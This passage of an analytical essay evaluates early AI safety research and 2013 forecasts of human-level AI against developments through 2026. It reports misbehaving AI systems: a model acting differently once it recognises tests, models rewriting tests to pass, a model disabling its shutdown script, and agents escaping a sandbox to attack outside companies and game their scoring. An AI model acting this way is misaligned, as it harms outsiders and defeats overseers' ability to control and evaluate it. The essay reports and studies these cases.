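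Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the modern version of the objection when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, Ng says that such AI may be hundreds or thousands of years away and adds, "I don't know how to productively work on that." The surveys give some reason to doubt his forecast, but even if HLMI was only twenty years away, there might have been no productive way to work on the problem yet. The best evidence on that is what came of the research people did at the time.

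### Early research that led to methods in use

The clearest success is training from human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and asked which was better. From the answers, a second network learned to give each clip a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

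P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. The system then practised whatever earned a high score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make, without anyone having written a definition of a backflip.

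Researchers at OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year. Developers were still training models on preferences in 2025 and 2026, often with another model making many of the comparisons.

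It is harder to say how much credit early safety funding deserves for learning from human preferences. Other computer scientists had already experimented with the idea, and the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came mostly from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The method also helped turn language models into popular products, which sped up the competition to build better ones. It teaches a model to produce what people approve of, which can differ from what is true or good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the model had become too flattering. Still, people concerned about long-term safety helped develop the technique, and it became part of how companies control their systems.

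A second line of work tries to find out what happens inside a neural network. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to make one artificial neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures suggested which features the neuron detected, such as fur, wheels or the edges of buildings. Olah's later teams looked for similar features in language models, and by 2024 Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, had identified millions in one of its models.

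In 2025 Anthropic used this kind of analysis when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Its researchers found internal signals that the model recognized some situations as tests. They suppressed these signals to see whether the model would behave worse, and in some cases it did. An ordinary test of the model's answers couldn't have shown this. The technique still explains only a small part of what a large model does. Many people outside the safety field also helped develop the technique.

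*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had a less direct influence. All three of Karnofsky's main advisers were among its six authors, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls it a landmark. It described how ordinary machine-learning systems could go wrong, with a cleaning robot as the main example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision instead of cleaning. Checking for this problem, called reward hacking, became a standard part of safety testing, and in 2025 developers were reporting language models that rewrote a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The paper gave researchers a problem they could study in existing systems, which answers part of Ng's objection, but it didn't solve the problem.

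### Early research that led nowhere

MIRI's main research up to 2017 has had almost no effect on how people build or control AI. Its mathematicians wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner could safely improve itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an AI that will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI can't fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI found partial ways around this problem, but today's language models don't choose their successors by formal proof.

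Its best-known result is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which describes a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities work like market prices, and the method guarantees that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Timelines Wiki calls the result a major breakthrough, and it may be one in the theory of reasoning. But the method is far too slow to run on real problems, and AI companies don't use it.

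When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it had doubts about this research. It compared the work it had reviewed to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. After a much more favourable outside review of *Logical Induction*, it gave MIRI another $3.75 million in 2017. By then MIRI had started new projects, which it kept mostly secret. At the end of 2020 it announced that they had largely failed.

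Research on switching machines off was closer to practical AI but was no more successful. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to stop a system from learning to avoid interruptions, which it might do if they lower its reward. They proved that one common learning method already avoids this problem and that a simple change fixes it in another. Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of AI predictions, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their proofs apply to systems that learn from repeated interruptions. In 2025 the testing group Palisade Research reported that an OpenAI language model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model seemed to do this to finish its task, a problem the 2016 proofs don't address.

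These examples are few and chosen with hindsight, and theoretical work sometimes finds a use decades later. Among them, though, the research that proved useful dealt with neural networks and began after deep learning had taken off. MIRI's agenda paid little attention to deep learning, as AI Impacts noted in 2017. Ng's objection was therefore partly right about the technical research of 2013, but it was wrong by 2016 and 2017, when the papers on human preferences and feature visualization were in progress.

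### People and institutions

Early funding had a clearer effect on who entered the field. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky still complaining in mid-2014 that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI. Two years later Peter heard a MIRI talk that was hard to tell apart from one by a speaker with mainstream connections. He credited much of the change to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute. In January 2015 MIRI helped the Future of Life Institute organize a conference in Puerto Rico that brought safety researchers together with leading figures in AI. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had programmes on AI safety.

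AI Impacts mentions several key researchers who left MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI, where they could work on real systems. These moves matter for judging the early grants, as Paul Christiano's career shows. In 2013 he wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and two others on how a logical system can describe its own truth, and four years later he led the work on human preferences. Judging MIRI only by its theorems would miss whatever it contributed to his interest in the problem. But nobody can measure MIRI's contribution, and he was a talented mathematician who might have reached the same subject without it.

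Institutions can also have effects that their donors didn't want. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the 2010 Singularity Summit, MIRI's conference on the future of AI, to get an introduction to Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. The conference thus helped to start one of the companies now competing to build AI. DeepMind also employed some of the first safety researchers in industry, so it is unclear whether helping to start it made the world safer or more dangerous. Similar doubts apply to Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah founded with several colleagues in 2021.

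These cases make it difficult to value field-building, because people trained to think about powerful AI may go on to make it safer, build it sooner, or both. Field-building could therefore do harm, whereas funding a theorem that nobody uses at worst wastes money.

### What more money could have bought in 2013

MIRI took in $1.72 million in 2013, including $0.37 million from selling assets, and spent $0.70 million. It ended the year with net assets worth about two and a half years of spending at that rate. It built this reserve partly out of prudence, since in 2011 it had held less than a year's expenses. But with that much in reserve, MIRI was not short of money for its existing researchers. A larger donation in 2013 would have helped only if MIRI could find more people to hire, and few people had the right skills and wanted to work on the problem.

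Even in late 2016 the field was very small. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 each. Excluding academics with grants, the field had the equivalent of about 11 to 14 full-time technical researchers. AI Impacts warned that slow hiring at the new university centres, if it happened, would limit the field's spending in 2017. At the 2013 level of spending, the $100 million in the earlier cost-per-life example would have funded the entire field for more than 65 years.

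Funders could have trained more researchers over time, though. If a doctoral student costs $70,000 a year for five years, the $7 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015 would have paid for 20 students. Twenty students who started in 2013 would have more than doubled the size of the technical field in 2016, and they would have finished in 2018, in time for the rapid progress in language models. Training them also fits Ord's advice to build up the field before doing most of the research.

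Finding supervisors would have been harder than finding the money. Almost no professor worked on long-term AI safety in 2013, and a student without a good supervisor might have spent five years on one of the lines of research that led nowhere. The nearly 300 applications in 2015 show that many academics would work on safety if someone paid them, but by then *Superintelligence*, Musk's donation and the Puerto Rico conference had made the subject more respectable. A similar call two years earlier would probably have attracted fewer and weaker applications, though it might also have made the subject respectable sooner.

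A funder could also have paid for better forecasts at low cost. Muehlhauser proposed repeating the TOP100 survey every three to five years, with perhaps 300 authors, and trying harder to get answers. He also wanted a Delphi study of people who had thought about the question for years and AI scientists who disagreed about it. Karnofsky had a similar idea but doubted that leading researchers would give it enough time. If such studies had started in 2013, they could have shown whether experts still gave early dates after careful thought, and how their views changed as deep learning improved.

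All of this would have cost a few million dollars in the first two or three years. It might have brought the growth of 2015 and 2016 forward by a year or two and given the field more people who understood neural networks. It could hardly have produced the later techniques in 2013, because the systems they were designed for did not yet exist.

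## How the forecasts compare with events up to 2026

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answers for different groups ranged from 2020 to 2024, and those years have all passed without HLMI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of 2022, could write essays and short programs but could not have taken over most people's jobs. The twenty years after the poll don't end until 2033, though, and by 2026 AI had improved so much that some researchers thought machines with general human ability already existed.

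### The 2012 definition and the systems of 2026

Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, a machine counts as HLMI if it is no worse than an ordinary person at most professions. The best-known evidence that AI is getting close comes from METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people need for a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR (2026) put it at about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, though a later correction lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. By May 2026 the newest model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

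The time horizon doubles every few months, but that doesn't mean ability doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly casts doubt on the early part of the trend. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks do get steadily harder, so the recent increases reflect real improvement.

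A model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, which few employers would accept from an employee. METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check, unlike much professional work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tests that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

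Data from real workplaces support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted. Naam thinks test builders choose neat tasks because a computer can mark them, and so miss the messiness of ordinary work. His evidence covers only a few months and hardly includes Anthropic, which had not published comparable data. But it comes from companies that know how to use AI and have strong reasons to use it, and other employers would probably find this harder.

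The best evidence for the other side is the speed of AI research. METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026, using staff interviews and internal data that included test results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

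In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argued that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with no human help, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit an obstacle. He also noted that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so at least one well-informed forecaster had been too cautious.

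Still, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A tool that doubles a profession's output also differs from a machine that can carry out the profession by itself.

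Even people who expect AI to advance very quickly think that second step is still to come. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November, whose title includes a forecast of an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Programming is one of the jobs AI does best, so if companies still need their programmers, it is hard to argue that a machine can already do most other jobs.

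Some people think that general AI already exists. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that its newest model, Astra, might mark the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews that October. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, but 52% said that it would require a fundamental breakthrough. The respondents also seem to have meant different things by AGI, since 23 thought it existed but only 20 thought existing methods were enough to build it.

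Cybernews asked about intellectual tasks, while Müller and Bostrom asked about professions in general. Whichever way "most professions" is read, many involve cooking, cleaning, building, driving or looking after people, and no robot can do most of these jobs. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, respondents placed wiring a house among the slowest of 39 tasks to automate. Grace and colleagues got similarly late dates for proving publishable mathematical theorems. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), people were already using AI by September 2026 to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. AI had made no comparable progress on electricians' work.

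No system therefore met the 2012 definition by November 2026. The answer is less clear if only office work counts, but the failures of judgement in METR's tests and the slow progress in real workplaces are good reasons to think no system met that standard either. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. Its author thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense but gets confused, makes things up and is poor at acting on its own. He expects that even after AI can do most of these jobs, it may take ten years before it does half of them in practice. That delay doesn't affect whether HLMI exists, because the 2012 definition requires only the ability.

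### What one outcome shows about a 10% forecast

The people who gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 thought it 90% likely not to arrive by then, so the fact that it didn't arrive does not show that they were wrong.

Suppose one forecaster in 2013 said 10% and another said 0.1%. The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

0.999 / 0.90 = 1.11

The outcome slightly favours the sceptic. A funder who trusted the two forecasters equally in 2013 should now put 53% on the sceptic and 47% on the other. If HLMI had arrived by 2022, the ratio would have been 0.10 / 0.001, or 100, in favour of the forecaster who said 10%, and the funder should have put 99% on that forecaster.

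The funder would need to see about 29 independent events fail to happen, each given a 10% chance by one forecaster and 0.1% by the sceptic, before the evidence favoured the sceptic by 20 to 1. Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents don't provide that many tests, because they all made forecasts about the same event. The AGI-09 conference survey and Kruel's interviews don't add independent tests either, though the years by which their respondents gave a 10% chance, 2020 and 2025 respectively, have also passed.

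Waiting longer helps surprisingly little in testing the forecasts. The next table interpolates linearly between the poll's medians and compares the results with a forecaster who gave HLMI no chance of arriving by each date.

| If there is no HLMI by | Chance given by all respondents | Ratio favouring the sceptic | Chance given by TOP100 | Ratio favouring the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 1.1 | 8% | 1.1 |
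| 2026 | 19% | 1.2 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 2033 | 34% | 1.5 | 24% | 1.3 |
| 2040 | 50% | 2.0 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 2070 | 84% | 6.4 | 90% | 10 |

Even if the twenty-year window closes without HLMI, a funder who initially trusted the sceptic and the respondents as a whole equally should favour the sceptic with only about 60% confidence. The continued absence of HLMI won't be enough to reject the 2013 forecasts with much confidence until late in the century.

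Some people made bolder forecasts, which are easier to judge. In a comment on the poll, Hiroshi Yamakawa wrongly predicted HLMI between 2017 and 2025. In Michie's 1972 poll, about 37 of the 62 respondents chose 50 years or less, so their dates have also passed. Muehlhauser was confident in 2016 that there would be no HLMI within ten years, and he was right.

AI's progress since 2013 is also evidence for judging the forecasts. Suppose both forecasters had been asked in 2013 how likely it was that, if HLMI hadn't arrived, AI would by 2026 complete programming tasks that take people several hours and noticeably speed up AI research. If the first had said 30% and the sceptic 3%, that progress would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1, or about 9 to 1 after allowing for the fact that HLMI hadn't arrived by 2022. These percentages are invented, and nobody can now find out what people would have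 said without hindsight. But someone who expected HLMI in a few centuries should have been more surprised by the systems of 2026 than someone who saw a real chance of it within ten years.

The ratio would be much smaller for a sceptic like Bob, who gave HLMI almost no chance before 2030 but an even chance by 2050. Rapid progress in the 2020s fits his forecast well. That progress counts mainly against Brooks's claim that people could ignore malevolent AI for a few hundred years, and against Hanson's assumption of a constant speed. It doesn't show that 10% by 2022 was the right number, because a forecaster could have been too optimistic about that date and still have understood better where the field was going.

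### How the experts' dates moved

Later surveys show how researchers responded to this progress. Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeated its Expert Survey on Progress in AI three times, using the stricter definition of HLMI that covers every task. The years below come from the average of respondents' probability curves, except for the 2024 figure, which is the year by which that survey reported a 50% chance of HLMI.

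| Survey | 10% year | 50% year | Years until the 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | – | 2042 | 18 |

Some accounts give 2059 as the 50% year for the 2022 survey, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first did, but the difference doesn't affect the trend. The 50% year barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 18 years in little more than two years. ChatGPT appeared between the second and third surveys and probably changed many researchers' minds.

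In these surveys, the expected wait for human-level AI shrank by 27 years while only eight years passed. If respondents had merely been choosing a respectable distance, as in the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, the wait should have stayed about the same. The much larger drop means that they either learned something important or overreacted to a few impressive products.

The 10% years moved less steadily. AI Impacts lists polls from 2017, 2018 and 2019 in which the median 10% years were 2035 (among AI experts), 2046 and 2039, all later than in 2016. The polls used different definitions and samples, so this may not be a real change of opinion. But respondents in the later AI Impacts surveys also gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower tasks that had appeared in the 2016 survey. The experts of 2016 may therefore have been too optimistic about particular tasks but, by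 later respondents' standards, too pessimistic about HLMI.

AI Impacts ran a survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey's dates. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also couldn't reflect anything that AI companies released in 2025 or 2026. Respondents still gave a far later date for a 50% chance, 2098, when asked about all occupations instead of all tasks.

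Another group of experts remained more cautious in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. These dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If a typical expert gives AGI an even chance by 2050 on that condition, their overall chance for 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%), so the year by which they give AGI an even chance overall is later than 2050.

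The panel's AGI must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI needs only typical performance in most professions, though it would have to do manual work too. The panel's standard is much higher for office work, so although its median of 2050 equals the TOP100's, the match doesn't show that expert opinion has stayed the same since 2013.

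Like the medians in 2013, the panel's median doesn't show how much probability experts give to early dates. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's first results, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any software engineer. One reader objected that the post had misreported the answers to this question, so the figure is doubtful. If it is roughly right, many experts who expect AGI around mid-century also see a serious chance of something close to it within a few years.

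### Safety problems that arrived before HLMI

In 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about the dangers of a machine that could do most human jobs. By 2026, systems that were much less capable than that were already doing harmful things that nobody had authorized.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack computers. The agents escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to work in and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agents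 attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test, so that they could outwit it. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers in charge of the test didn't know the attack was happening.

This resembles the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described ten years earlier, using the example of a cleaning robot. Knowing about the problem did not prevent a large and public case of it.

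Other developers soon reported similar incidents. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations during tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. One model published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

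Neither incident was a catastrophe, and both happened during tests in which people had asked the models to hack something, though the models attacked the wrong targets. A sceptic could reasonably blame careless engineers and say that better isolation would have prevented both. If so, the incidents provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would try to escape human control, but they still show that companies were running agents able to damage outsiders before they could reliably keep them within limits.

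### Whether HLMI was the right deadline

Funders in 2013 who used the polls to time safety research had to assume that the danger would arrive with HLMI or soon after. But Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by how many professions a machine can do, and an agent can do harm with skill in just one area, such as breaking into computers, even if it can't do most other jobs.

A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone had a chance to observe HLMI, which would make forecasts of HLMI a poor guide to how close the danger is. That seems too strong, because many of the skills that make a system dangerous, such as planning, programming and persuading people, also help it do jobs. The arrival dates of dangerous AI and HLMI should therefore be related, though one can come long before the other.

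Suppose a seriously dangerous system comes ten years before HLMI. On the TOP100's medians, the chance of such a system by 2033 is then the same as the chance of HLMI by 2043, about 39%, while the chance of HLMI itself by 2033 is about 24%. Under the readiness rule, a funder in 2013 who expected the research to take twenty years should have started at once if being a year late was at least 1.6 times as bad as being a year early. With HLMI as the deadline, the ratio had to be at least 3.2.

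Some harms hardly depended on HLMI. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. For large-scale manipulation of public opinion the figure was 77%, and for powerful AI with badly set goals it was only 46%. According to Portfolio, the median respondent still put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

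HLMI can also be defended as a rough deadline for the most extreme risk. The agents of July 2026 could attack a company, but people discovered the attack and stopped them. A system that nobody could stop would need to be better than people at many things, including obtaining money and computers and anticipating attempts to shut it down. Such a system would be closer to HLMI or superintelligence than to a talented hacker. Researchers can also study real failures by weaker systems, which supports Ord's advice to leave much of the technical work until the problem is nearer.

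Researchers disagree about how much time remains between the two. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who led the early work on training from human preferences, said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He said this although AI still couldn't do most people's jobs. His expertise deserves weight, but people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely than others to find the danger pressing.

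If AI speeds up its own development, safety researchers could also have less time to do the same amount of work. The experts surveyed in December 2024 put their 50% year at 2042. If AI companies made the 16 years of progress expected between 2026 and 2042 at twice the expected speed, they would finish in 2034. This is only an illustration, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks at one company, and some respondents had probably already allowed for acceleration. Safety researchers can use AI too, and their work might speed up by as much. But part of their work is designing useful tests of AI, and METR found that models were still bad at this.

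A pollster in 2012 could have asked when machines would be able to break into well-protected computers, work for days without supervision or do most AI research. The answers might have been no more accurate than those about HLMI, but a funder would have known from each milestone which safety methods the world needed by the time machines reached it.
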